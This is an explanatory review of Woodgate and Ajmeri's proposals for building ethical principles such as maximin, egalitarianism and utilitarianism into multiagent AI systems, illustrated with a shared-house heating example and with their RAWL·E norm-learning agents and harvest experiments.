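# Woodgate and Ajmeri's Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible Multiagent AI Systems

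## What macro ethics is and what Woodgate and Ajmeri propose

In AI research, macro ethics is ethics applied to a whole system of people and software, including the values people bring to it and the rules that govern it. Since 2022, Jessica Woodgate and Nirav Ajmeri, computer scientists at the University of Bristol, have been developing a proposal for software to handle conflicts between people by reasoning with principles from moral philosophy, such as John Rawls's rule of raising the position of the worst-off.

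The conflicts are mostly small. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in the preprint later retitled *Normative Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, give the example of a smart home where a program must set the heating for people who want different things. To make their example concrete, suppose three people share the house. Ann and Ben get hot easily and want to keep the bill low, while Clara gets cold easily. No temperature suits all three, but the program has to choose one.

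The program is an agent, which is software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts without waiting for instructions each time. If each tenant has an agent to argue for what they want, the agents form a multiagent system, meaning several software agents acting in a shared environment. The agents, the tenants and the social rules of the house together make up a sociotechnical system. Values are what the tenants hold important, such as comfort or thrift. Norms are standards of expected behaviour, such as leaving the thermostat alone after midnight or giving whoever is ill the final word.

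Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, a short student paper, classifies the problems such a system can face. Two norms may conflict, as when Clara falls ill after midnight. A norm may conflict with a tenant's values, or one tenant's values with another's. Sometimes nothing conflicts, but somebody must still weigh several preferences fairly.

Agents of this kind often learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. The designer decides what earns reward, so an agent rewarded only for Clara's comfort will learn to keep Clara warm even when this is worse for Ann and Ben.

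### From the single agent to the system

Woodgate and Ajmeri take the idea of looking past the single agent from Chopra and Singh's *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (2018). Chopra and Singh use "ethics in the small" for the decisions of individual agents and "ethics in the large" for the ethics of the sociotechnical system around those agents. Woodgate and Ajmeri rename these micro ethics and macro ethics.

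The trolley problem is a standard example of the small kind of ethics. In it, an agent must either let five people die or save them by killing one. Researchers had begun polling the public about versions of it for self-driving cars, and Chopra and Singh dismiss such polls as "little more than parlor games". They prefer the case of Jean Valjean, who in *Les Misérables* steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Both stealing and letting the family starve are wrong. Chopra and Singh fault the society that left Valjean only those two choices, and they decline to judge him.

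Judging a society requires more information than judging an act. One needs to know who the stakeholders are, what they value, which norms they have adopted, and what outcomes have resulted. In Chopra and Singh's example of driverless cars, passengers value their privacy, so the stakeholders adopt a norm that lets the manufacturer record operational data but not share it with third parties without consent. The manufacturer then monitors what passengers talk about and uses it to target advertisements. This breaks no norm, but the outcome conflicts with the privacy the norm was meant to protect. Stakeholders address such conflicts through governance, which means designing norms, checking whether people and machines behave as expected, and revising the norms based on what they find.

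From this, Chopra and Singh define a system as ethical at a given moment, relative to a set of values V, if and only if its outcomes at that moment fit V. The same system can therefore be ethical one year and unethical the next, or ethical by its own values but not by a neighbour's.

The definition takes V as given, which is a problem in the heating case because an outcome that aligns with Ann's values fails Clara's, and vice versa. Chopra and Singh would have the stakeholders deliberate and perhaps vote, with software to help them. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) want a more systematic approach. Their paper, *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, appeared in the "Blue Sky" track, for speculative ideas, at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. Like Chopra and Singh, they focus on governing the whole system, but they add that normative principles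 should guide the resolution when a system misjudges people's values or when norms conflict. They aim to categorise principles that AI researchers had not yet used and find systematic ways of building principles into reasoning, so as to reach consistent responses to what they call multiple-user social dilemmas.

This proposal departs from Chopra and Singh more than the shared vocabulary suggests. They doubt that broad principles can work at all. They point out that centuries of moral philosophy have produced no universal answer, that the economist Amartya Sen has shown the leading principles to be incompatible with one another, and that no agent can compute all the consequences of its actions. They advise relying on the concrete norms of the system instead, much as a driving school teaches pupils to keep their hands on the wheel rather than how to resolve moral dilemmas.

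Clear norms can guide an agent, but Woodgate and Ajmeri want principles to help when norms conflict or don't cover a situation. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024), the published version of their survey, uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics concerns what is right in shaping the law, while soft ethics concerns what one ought to do over and above existing norms, for instance when they offer no guidance. The survey also describes the difficulty of computation as an open problem for any principle that judges acts by their consequences.

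In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020), Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, including Singh, had called for research both on systems that reflect their stakeholders' values and on individual agents that function effectively within them.

### The argument for principles

Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, makes the case for principles most briefly, starting from the gap between *is* and *ought*. Records of what people do and surveys of what they prefer describe how things are. If the heating agent learns from last winter's settings, and Clara gave way every evening because the other two outvoted her, the agent will learn that Clara gives way. More data of the same sort will not settle whether she should. In the survey, Woodgate and Ajmeri make the same complaint about an earlier proposal to resolve moral ties by looking up how similar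 decisions had gone before.

On this argument, principles can fill the gap because philosophers justify them independently of what people do. A machine can also use them, because a principle implies propositions that must be true of a plan of action for the plan to count as ethical, and a program can check propositions. Let *u*ᵢ(*a*) be the well-being of person *i* if the agent takes action *a*. Utilitarianism, the principle of maximizing total well-being, permits *a* only if Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*b*) for every available alternative *b*. Maximin, which is Rawls's rule, permits *a* only if minᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ minᵢ *u*ᵢ(*b*) for every *b*. Some invented scores for the house illustrate these checks. At 22 degrees the bill is so high that even Clara benefits little from the warmth.

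| Setting | Ann | Ben | Clara | Total | Lowest | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 8 |
| 19 °C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| 22 °C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A utilitarian agent picks 17 degrees and a maximin agent picks 19. An agent that makes well-being as equal as possible, which is one reading of egalitarianism, picks 22.

The remaining advantage is that the reasons for a decision are explicit. If someone asks why the house is at 19 degrees, the agent or its designer can cite maximin and the arguments for it. A system that has only learned a pattern from data can't give a comparable justification. Woodgate and Ajmeri connect this with accountability, since a stated principle exposes the moral assumptions behind a choice.

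The weak point is the claim about independent justification. No *ought* follows from an *is* alone, and a principle supplies the missing premise. But logically any *ought* will do: "obey whoever pays the most rent" fills the gap as well as maximin does. The argument therefore depends on how the principle is justified, and philosophers have produced serious justifications for principles that contradict one another, as the three settings in the table do. The designer now faces the gap instead of the agent, because choosing among these principles is a contested moral judgement that does not follow from the data or from logic.

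The scores also depend on a second judgement of the same kind, about how to define welfare. In the first version of the survey, Woodgate and Ajmeri found that every principle needed such a definition before anyone could implement it, and that the candidates ranged from pleasure and satisfied preferences to income or the ability to do certain things. These definitions can give the same person different scores. For example, if welfare means getting what one asks for, a tenant who has learned to ask for little will score well even in a cold room.

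Moving the gap still helps, because Clara can object to a principle the designer has written down far more easily than to a pattern in a training set. But it leaves the designer with considerable power over the tenants, as Woodgate admits. Even if one principle held true in every situation, reasonable people would still disagree about what is right, so building a single moral doctrine into AI may impose beliefs on people who reject them. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Rawls to argue that AI deployed in society's basic sociotechnical systems must meet a standard of public justification, which is a separate test from whether its principle is true. On that view, a designer who picked maximin for good philosophical reasons would still owe the tenants a justification they could accept.

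Woodgate and Ajmeri propose using several principles. They argue that all moral theories have some counter-intuitive implications, so an agent should weigh principles against one another or use each where it works best. In the survey, they borrow a comparison with programming languages: people learn several and choose one to suit the problem. Using several principles protects against the known failures of any one. For example, a utilitarian agent with maximin as a check would not leave Clara at a score of 1 to raise the total.

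It helps less with the problem of the designer. Somebody must still decide which principles to include and how to combine them, and a rule for combining moral principles is itself a moral rule. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, which introduces the agent design PriENE, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) accept that the principles may conflict with each other. The survey lists ways others have suggested to handle such conflicts, including treating the choice of a principle as a vote or treating moral disagreement as a risk to manage. It also raises the possibility of asking the people affected which principles they prefer. This most directly addresses Clara's objection, though it returns the argument to people's preferences, where it began.

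An early experiment by Woodgate ran into the same difficulty. It simulated a smart-heating system in which each stakeholder had a fixed ranking of values. At every time step, the agents submitted their preferences, and a central module applied an ethical principle to reach a collective decision. Woodgate measured health, wealth and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Maximin did best at maximising payoffs and egalitarianism at distributing resources fairly, so the most suitable principle depended on the measure. The results were preliminary and reported without figures. The paper also doesn't explain whether "payoffs" means the total. If it does, one would expect a utilitarian rule to do best. As it stands, the finding gives a designer no neutral way to choose a principle, since the designer must first choose a measure.

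### Ethical principles and AI principles

"Principle" has another common use in this field. Governments, companies and academics have issued many lists of principles for AI, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these AI principles and define them as ends that the development and use of AI ought to promote. They use "ethical principle" to mean a rule drawn from philosophical theory that implies which actions are morally acceptable. Ethical principles are supposed to supply the procedure that AI principles lack for reaching their goals.

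They illustrate this with fairness, which they define, following an earlier review of AI guidelines, as the mitigation of unwanted bias and discrimination. A developer told to make a hiring system fair has little guidance on how to do it. Egalitarianism, the principle that people are in some fundamental sense equal, gives the developer the aim of reducing inequality. From that aim, the developer can derive a rule specific enough to program, namely that opportunities must be equally open to all applicants.

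The example works, but most of the difficulty is in the last step. "People are fundamentally equal" is not much easier to code than "be fair", and the survey itself divides egalitarianism into four sub-types that equalise different things: harms, opportunities, the effects of luck, and autonomy. Woodgate and Ajmeri also report a known defect of equal opportunity from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, which is that a society can satisfy it fully while only a minority has any realistic prospect of taking the opportunity up. So the difference between ethical principles and AI principles looks like one of degree. Ethical principles are closer to a procedure, but a designer still has to interpret them. The vocabulary also overlaps, since non-maleficence is both an AI principle and a sub-type of egalitarianism.

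### How the survey changed

The survey went through three main versions. The August 2022 preprint, *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, had a tree of principles with 25 nodes. The September 2023 version, *Normative Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, had 23 principles, and the article published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2024, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, has 21. The count fell even though the number of papers reviewed rose. Some of the change is a matter of classification. The 2024 tree no longer includes the disparate impact doctrine, which asks for equal or proportional representation of groups in an outcome, and Woodgate and Ajmeri stopped using "teleology" as a heading over consequentialism and virtue ethics. They also corrected the first version's description of egalitarianism, which mistakenly said that it maximises the disparity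 between stakeholders instead of minimising it.

The more important shift is in emphasis, from governance to how AI systems reason. In 2022 Woodgate and Ajmeri wrote about governance, in which stakeholders try to align their system's norms with their values and principles help them resolve disagreements. Most of the research they had reviewed made no explicit connection with sociotechnical systems, which they considered a gap. By 2023 they had dropped "macro ethics" from the title, and their stated aim was responsible AI systems whose own reasoning takes account of human values. In the 2024 article they restore the phrase, but as a perspective on how AI should reason. They discuss governance near the end, where they describe supporting it as "an application" of principles.

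Chopra and Singh had sharply distinguished between using social context to inform an agent's decisions and turning that context into a system that people can specify and change. The 2022 papers aimed at a system governed in this way. The 2024 article leans towards informing the agent's decisions, as do RAWL·E and PriENE, the learning systems that Woodgate and Ajmeri later built.

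## The taxonomy of 21 ethical principles and how they become computations

A builder who wants to use ethical principles needs to know which ones exist and what each would require of a program. Woodgate and Ajmeri collected the principles that computer scientists had discussed, arranged them in a tree, and recorded how people had turned them into code.

### How Woodgate and Ajmeri reviewed the literature

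Woodgate and Ajmeri followed Kitchenham and Charters's guidelines for systematic reviews in software engineering so that others could repeat the work. They searched the University of Bristol's online library, with Google Scholar as a backup, for papers that combined a term such as "AI" or "multi-agent" with one such as "ethics" or "maximin". They looked at up to five pages of results from each service, followed citations in the papers they kept, and added any new principles they found to the search terms. The first search, on 23 May 2022, produced 57 papers. Searches on 14 January 2023 and 1 February 2024 added 10 and 14, for a total of 81.

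The article reports that the first search returned 3.74 million hits on Google Scholar and 998,613 in the Bristol library. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, gave the same two numbers for a first search on 1 June 2021. Two searches a year apart are unlikely to return identical counts, so the article probably reuses the older figures. This does little harm, because Woodgate and Ajmeri never meant to read millions of results. The five-page limit matters more because it favours whatever the search engines rank highly. The review is therefore better evidence of which principles are prominent in computer science than of how many papers use each one. Woodgate and Ajmeri list the limit among the threats to the review's validity, along with their restriction to papers in English.

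The taxonomy has three families of principles. Deontology judges an act by rules, rights and duties; virtue ethics focuses on the character of whoever acts; and consequentialism judges an act by its outcome.

| Family | Principle | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Egalitarianism | Non-maleficence, equality of opportunity, luck, autonomy |
| | Proportionalism | Libertarian, desert-based |
| | Kantian ethics | |
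| Virtue ethics | | |
| Consequentialism | Utilitarianism | Act utilitarianism (with a hedonic version below it), rule utilitarianism |
| | Maximin | |
| | Envy-freeness | |
| | Do no harm | Do no instrumental harm |
| | Doctrine of double effect | |

The total of 21 counts every entry, including the three families. A builder looking for distinct rules to program will find fewer.

### Dividing ten hours of heating

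The principles that matter most to Ann, Ben and Clara concern distributive justice, or who should get how much of something. For these, the survey relies on *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), in which Leben writes several principles as functions for a program to optimise.

Leben imagines a planner with a total *S* to divide among *n* people. An egalitarian planner minimises Σᵢ ℓ(*d*ᵢ, *S*/*n*), where *d*ᵢ is what person *i* receives and ℓ measures its distance from an equal share. Leben's libertarian planner replaces the equal share with *S* × *R*ᵢ/Σ*R*, a share proportional to the person's contribution *R*ᵢ. Leben then splits each contribution into luck and work. A desert-based planner counts only the work, *W*ᵢ, so the target becomes *S* × *W*ᵢ/Σ*W*. Instead of using a target share, utilitarian and maximin planners estimate how well off each division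 would leave everyone. The utilitarian planner then maximises the sum, and the maximin planner maximises the minimum.

Leben illustrates these rules with two people dividing ten dollars, but they can also be applied to three. Suppose the tenants have heaters in their own rooms and share a prepaid account. Ann pays in £6, Ben £3 and Clara £1, which buys 10 hours of heating. Ann won £2 of her £6 on a scratch card, and all the other money came from work. Ann and Ben have warm rooms and start with a well-being of 4, while Clara starts at 0. Each hour of heating adds one point for whoever gets it.

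| Rule | Ann | Ben | Clara | What the program must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | The number of people |
| Libertarian | 6 | 3 | 1 | What each person contributed |
| Desert-based | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | How much of each contribution was luck |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 6 | How well off each person would be, on a common scale |
| Utilitarian | any | any | any | How much each person gains from an hour |

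The utilitarian program ranks every division of the hours equally because each adds ten points. If Clara gained two points an hour instead of one, it would give her all ten hours.

The information gets harder to obtain further down the table. The account already holds a record of payments, but somebody has to decide what counts as luck. Leben's main objection to desert is that nobody can properly separate it from luck, since people work hard partly because of their upbringing and genes, which they did not earn. If Ann's wages are partly due to a good school, her share should fall again, and it is not obvious where to stop.

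Libertarian shares avoid the problem by ignoring where contributions came from, so they preserve any inequality that existed beforehand. Clara may have paid in only £1 because a disability keeps her from working more. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest that taking luck into account could help in such cases, but here it only discounts Ann's good luck. That raises Clara's share from 1 hour to 1.25 without compensating her for the disability.

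Their survey also inverts the proportional rule, dividing the total contribution by the individual's. In this house, that would give Ann a claim of 1.67, Ben 3.33 and Clara 10. A builder would do better to use Leben's formula.

### Equality of what?

The sub-types of egalitarianism equalise something other than the shares. Leben's main example, an invented parole algorithm, shows how much this changes the calculation. The algorithm labels 600 white and 200 black prisoners as high or low risk. In both groups, it labels half the prisoners high risk and 90% of those reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by these two measures. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, it labels about 10% of the white prisoners and 17% of the black prisoners as high risk.

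Non-maleficence requires harms to be distributed equally but allows benefits to be unequal, so the algorithm violates it by wrongly labelling prisoners as high risk at unequal rates. The algorithm also wrongly labels as low risk 7% of the white prisoners who reoffend and 36% of the black prisoners who do. Non-maleficence allows this disparity because a mistaken release benefits the prisoner. But the release also harms the public, which is why Leben doubts that anyone can cleanly separate harms from benefits.

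As a statistical test, equality of opportunity compares only people who have the relevant trait, such as qualified applicants for a job. The parole algorithm fails this test too, since it identifies 93% of white reoffenders but only 64% of black ones. Leben classes the test under desert, while Woodgate and Ajmeri class equality of opportunity under egalitarianism. Another weakness, which Woodgate and Ajmeri take from Fleurbaey, is that the principle allows some people to end up destitute as long as everyone had an equal start.

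Luck egalitarianism aims to remove inequalities that people did not choose, so a program must measure luck, which raises the same problem as desert. The philosopher Reuben Binns adds that some chosen disadvantages, such as those that come from looking after dependants, also seem to deserve compensation. To apply equality of autonomy, a program must score the range and quality of each person's options and their competence to choose among them. Fleurbaey argues that equality of autonomy fails as an ethical aim where some people have far more power or information than others.

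In 2022, Woodgate and Ajmeri found no existing program for non-maleficence, luck egalitarianism or equality of autonomy. Their 2024 entries for these three principles mostly describe how someone could write one, so the tree includes both principles that people have programmed and proposals for programming others.

### Well-being and envy

Utilitarianism and maximin both need well-being scores that a program can compare across people. Jeremy, a program by Anderson and colleagues, was an early attempt to supply them. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes how it implements hedonic act utilitarianism, which identifies well-being with pleasure. For each action and each person affected, the user enters a rough estimate of the pleasure or displeasure and how likely it is. Jeremy then recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure. The arithmetic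 is easy, but the quality of the recommendation depends on how well the user guesses other people's feelings.

Rule utilitarianism selects the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. A program by Berreby and colleagues adds up the weights of all the actions that fall under a rule, and forbids those actions if the rule does more harm than good overall. It could forbid Jean Valjean to steal the loaf even if this theft would do more good than harm. The standard difficulty is that each sensible exception to the rule brings the method closer to judging acts one by one.

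Maximin uses only the lowest score, so it doesn't account for how large the gap above Clara becomes. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that the most privileged group can remain far ahead even as the worst-off group improves.

Envy-freeness requires only that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own, so the program needs each person's ranking of the bundles but no common scale. If the ten hours are all alike and everyone wants more of them, only equal shares are envy-free. But if Ann wants heat in the morning and Clara wants it in the evening, an unequal split may leave neither envious. An envy-free allocation may not exist when things are indivisible. If one tenant has to clean the oven, that tenant will envy the other two. Sun and colleagues therefore accept a weaker condition, that removing a single chore from the envious person's list would end the envy. Tenants may also not be honest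 about what they envy.

### Motives, means and character

The remaining principles require a program to represent why an agent acts. For Kantian ethics, Limarga and colleagues have the agent simulate a world in which everyone adopts its principle and check whether that world is ideal. Berreby and colleagues encode Kant's ban on using people as mere means as a rule that forbids any action affecting someone when that effect is not the action's aim. Read literally, this rule would stop the heating program from ever lowering the temperature to save money, since that would chill Clara, which is not the aim. Woodgate and Ajmeri acknowledge that strict versions of the ban forbid too much.

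The doctrine of double effect is more permissive. It allows an action with a bad effect if the action is itself good or neutral, the agent intends the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good sufficiently outweighs the bad. A program must therefore represent which effects cause which and how good or bad each one is. "Do no harm" is simpler but gives no guidance when every option harms someone. "Do no instrumental harm" permits harm as a side effect.

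Virtue ethics is the hardest to program because a virtue is not a property of any single act. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote a formal definition of admiration, and their agents acquire a trait after admiring enough instances of it in others. But the agents learn virtues only if they admire the right people, and ideas of virtue vary across cultures and over time.

### The builder's choices

Woodgate and Ajmeri ask a builder to choose a technique, an architecture and a principle, and to decide whether the program will apply rules, develop virtues or evaluate consequences.

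The techniques are logic, probabilistic reasoning, learning, optimisation and reasoning from past cases. Logic suits principles that permit or forbid actions, such as double effect, and people can inspect its reasoning. Optimisation suits principles that rank outcomes, and most of the maximin papers in the review use it. Probabilistic models handle uncertain outcomes, and case-based systems compare a new dilemma with old ones. The survey's tables list only two papers that used reinforcement learning, neither for maximin or egalitarianism. This partly reflects the age of the literature. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, point out that reviews of machine ethics before 2020 tend to omit reinforcement learning agents.

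Architecture concerns how ethics is built into the machine. In a top-down design, the builder programs it in directly. Lera-Leri and colleagues, for example, treat a group decision as the point closest to what everyone wants, and a single parameter, *p*, determines which principle is applied. For the thermostat, their method would choose the temperature *t* that minimises Σᵢ |*t* − *t*ᵢ|ᵖ, where *t*ᵢ is the temperature person *i* wants. Suppose Ann and Ben want 17 degrees and Clara wants 21. With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance and picks 17, the utilitarian answer. As *p* grows, the largest distance dominates and the result approaches 19, the maximin answer.

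A bottom-up system learns from observed behaviour without any explicit principle. Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from people's actions what reward they seem to be pursuing. Their paper names no ethical principle, so Woodgate and Ajmeri made an exception to their selection rule to include it. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest that future work could align learned behaviour with principles. As it stands, the method faces the is-ought problem, since how people act does not establish how they should act.

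Hybrid designs combine principles specified by the builder with behaviour learned from experience. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, for example, first formalise whether an action is good or bad and how good it is, then turn this into a reward that the agent learns to pursue alongside its ordinary task.

The two surveys disagree on some of these labels, and Zhong and colleagues concede that the distinction between bottom-up and hybrid depends on interpretation. Woodgate and Ajmeri class the logic program by Berreby and colleagues as hybrid because it observes the context, while Zhong and colleagues class it as top-down. Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgements, is hybrid in one survey and bottom-up in the other. A builder would do better to ask where a system's moral content comes from than which label applies.

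Woodgate and Ajmeri mainly want builders to be specific about which principle they use. Many papers cite only "deontology" or "consequentialism", which is too vague to determine what a program should compute. Once builders have picked a principle, the choice among rules, virtues and consequences largely follows from its family. Those who choose rules must still decide whether a rule is strict or allows exceptions.

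Woodgate and Ajmeri also sorted the papers by type of contribution. A large majority discuss ethics in general terms or consider how to represent it in a model. The fewest concern human-AI interaction and decentralised group decisions, in which several agents decide without a central module. The tables list only five papers on decentralised decisions. This is a serious gap for macro ethics, because if each tenant in a house has their own agent, the agents may well have to decide this way.

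### Where the tree puts things and what it omits

The tree places egalitarianism under deontology and maximin under consequentialism, as Leben had done. Leben's reason is that egalitarian and proportional rules start from what people have a right to, whereas utilitarian and maximin rules start from how well off people end up. This makes sense for the ten hours of heating, where a program can compute equal shares without any data on well-being. It makes much less sense when the aim is to equalise satisfied preferences, as Murukannaiah and colleagues propose. Egalitarian and maximin programs then use the same scores for the same outcomes, and differ only in that the first computes the gap between scores and the second computes the lowest score. The survey defines deontology as judging an act independently of its outcome, which does not describe this egalitarian program.

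Maximin fits its family badly for a different reason. Rawls developed his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described it as deontological. He also gave equal basic liberties priority over economic gains for the worst-off, but the survey's version keeps only the instruction to maximise the minimum utility. A program following it could silence Ben if that made Clara better off, which would violate Rawls's theory. Maximin in this literature is best read as a formula that Rawls inspired rather than as his account of justice.

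Woodgate and Ajmeri recommend principles partly because a designer can cite the arguments behind them. A designer who classifies maximin under consequentialism may cite the wrong arguments, even though the misclassification doesn't change the code. Woodgate and Ajmeri say, though, that the philosophical relations among the theories are outside their scope.

The omissions are more serious. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave out Confucian, Hindu, Shinto and religious ethics because these would need their own taxonomies, and they call for future work on them. They are right about the amount of work, but someone who builds a system by picking principles from the taxonomy will choose only from Western philosophy, even if the tenants reason about their duties in other terms.

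They also exclude the ethic of care, which bases morality on relationships and on responsibility for vulnerable or dependent people. In 2022 they argued that it does not identify a particular action. By 2024 they argued instead that philosophers disagree about whether care is a theory in itself or a practice or virtue that supplements other theories. Neither reason is very convincing, because virtue ethics also struggles to identify particular actions, yet it has its own branch of the tree. Care would matter in this house, where one tenant is more vulnerable to cold than the others.

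The tree is stronger on distributive justice than other surveys are. Woodgate and Ajmeri built on a 2021 survey of machine ethics by Tolmeijer and colleagues, adapting its categories of technique and evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues had grouped implementations by broad type of ethical theory. Woodgate and Ajmeri divided these types further and recorded the encodings for each principle.

Zhong and colleagues concentrate on single agents and set algorithmic fairness aside. Their table of ethical sources has no entry for egalitarianism, proportionalism, maximin or envy-freeness, but it does include several sources missing from Woodgate and Ajmeri's tree, such as W. D. Ross's theory of duties that can outweigh one another, Asimov's laws of robotics, the laws of war and the UK's Highway Code. They also give far more space to datasets of moral judgements, including the Moral Machine experiment,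 which gathered over 40 million decisions about self-driving cars. Their work would be more useful to someone building a single robot that must obey domain rules, while Woodgate and Ajmeri's tree is more useful for dividing heat among three tenants, provided the builder checks the formulas against the original papers.

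## RAWL·E: agents that learn norms under Rawls's maximin principle

RAWL·E is a design for agents that learn by trial and error and get extra reward for helping whoever is worst off. It builds on two earlier systems Ajmeri helped create. One of them, *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), describes agents that make ethical decisions but do not learn. In its example, an agent on Frank's phone decides who may see his location while he is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who values privacy. For each option, the agent computes the total loss across both men's values and the largest single loss, then weighs the two. Sharing with everyone has the smallest total loss, 4.5, but 4 of that falls on Harold's privacy. The agent therefore shares only with Frank's mother, which raises the total loss to 5 but lowers the largest single loss to 2.

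Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, built agents that learn if-then rules for when to ring their users' phones, based on a weighted sum of the payoffs to everyone affected. In a society that weighted everyone equally and whose agents explained their actions, the only general norm that emerged was to ring for every call. This raised payoffs overall, even though a user who answers a stranger's casual call loses 1.5. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object that a sum can hide this kind of unfairness, so their RAWL·E agents look at the lowest score instead.

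### One step of a RAWL·E agent

The agents live on a grid where berries grow. At each step, an agent moves, eats a berry from its bag or throws one to another agent. Its well-being is the number of days it has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries. Every agent can observe every other agent's well-being.

Suppose an agent throws a berry to the agent with the fewest days left. The ethics module, the part of the program that applies maximin, takes the list of everyone's well-being before and after the throw and finds the lowest figure in each. It then issues a sanction *F*:

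- *F* = +0.4 if the lowest well-being rose
- *F* = 0 if it stayed the same
- *F* = −0.4 if it fell

This is a self-directed sanction, a reward or penalty that an agent gives itself for how its action affects others. Woodgate and colleagues compare it to feeling happy about having helped or guilty about having failed to. The agent adds the sanction, *F*, to the reward *r* from the environment, so that it learns from *r*′ = *r* + *F*. Adding a term to the reward like this is called reward shaping.

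The agent learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring, immediately and later. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores each step and trains the network on random batches of these steps, moving each estimate towards the reward that followed. If throws to the worst-off agent keep earning a bonus, their estimates rise and the agent throws more often in similar situations.

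A separate norms module records each behaviour as an if-then rule and scores its fitness:

fitness = number of uses × *r*′ × λ^age

Here λ is a decay rate, so old behaviours lose fitness. When the store is too full, the module discards the least fit behaviours. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. The experiments had four agents, so all four had to share a behaviour, since three would be only 75%.

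As printed, these norms have no influence on what the agents do. The norms module records each step after the network has chosen the action and learned from the reward, and agents don't observe the recorded norms when they next choose. In Agrawal and colleagues' phone system, by contrast, each agent combines the predicted rewards of the rules that apply and takes the action with the highest value. RAWL·E's norms are a record of shared habits, and they are norms only in a weak sense because no agent penalises another for breaking them. The record does help a person see what the networks have learned.

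### What the rewards encourage

Agents in the experiments' baseline society have the same kind of network but no ethics module. They already get some reward for throwing berries, but more for eating them. The following table compares the immediate rewards when an agent has a berry and could use it to help the worst-off.

| Action | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
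| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The sanction makes the immediate reward for throwing higher than for eating. A baseline agent gains 0.5 by eating instead of throwing, whereas a RAWL·E agent loses 0.5. Later rewards also affect what the network learns.

However, the figure of 0.4 for eating depends on which of two sanction rules the agents used. Woodgate and colleagues' description of the experiment gives an agent −0.4 if it could have improved the lowest well-being but did something else. Their formula gives −0.4 only if the lowest well-being falls. Ignoring the small loss of health at every step, eating a berry from the bag leaves well-being unchanged, because it turns stored food into the same amount of health. The formula therefore gives a sanction of 0, which makes eating worth 0.8. Throwing is still worth more, but by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

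The formula uses only the two lists of well-being, but the other rule depends on what each alternative action would have achieved, and the printed algorithm has no step for working this out.

Both rules depend only on whether the lowest score changes, so a tiny improvement earns as much as a large one. If two agents tie for last place, throwing a berry to one of them earns no bonus because the other is still at the minimum.

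### The harvest experiments

Woodgate and colleagues tested RAWL·E in two scenarios, each with four agents. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can pick only berries in trees and short agents only berries on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick berries only in its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. They ran each society for 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps, ending an episode early if all the agents died.

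They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 as one member of a large group comes to hold everything. For *n* agents with well-being *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *m*, a standard formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)

For example, four agents with 7, 11, 14 and 19 days left have a Gini index of about 0.19, while four with 11, 14, 16 and 19 days left have one of about 0.11. These invented societies are close to the average results for the allotment harvest, shown below. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

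| Measure | Baseline | RAWL·E | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Episode length in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

The worst-off agent's well-being was about 50% higher in the RAWL·E society than in the baseline society. The other three agents' combined well-being, calculated by subtracting the lowest score from the total, was also higher, at 48.98 days compared with 44.32. But the RAWL·E societies lasted less than one step longer on average, a difference that Woodgate and colleagues call negligible.

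The capabilities harvest showed the same pattern with smaller gains. In the full version of the paper, Woodgate and colleagues report that the lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69 and the total from 35.25 to 37.05, while the Gini index fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

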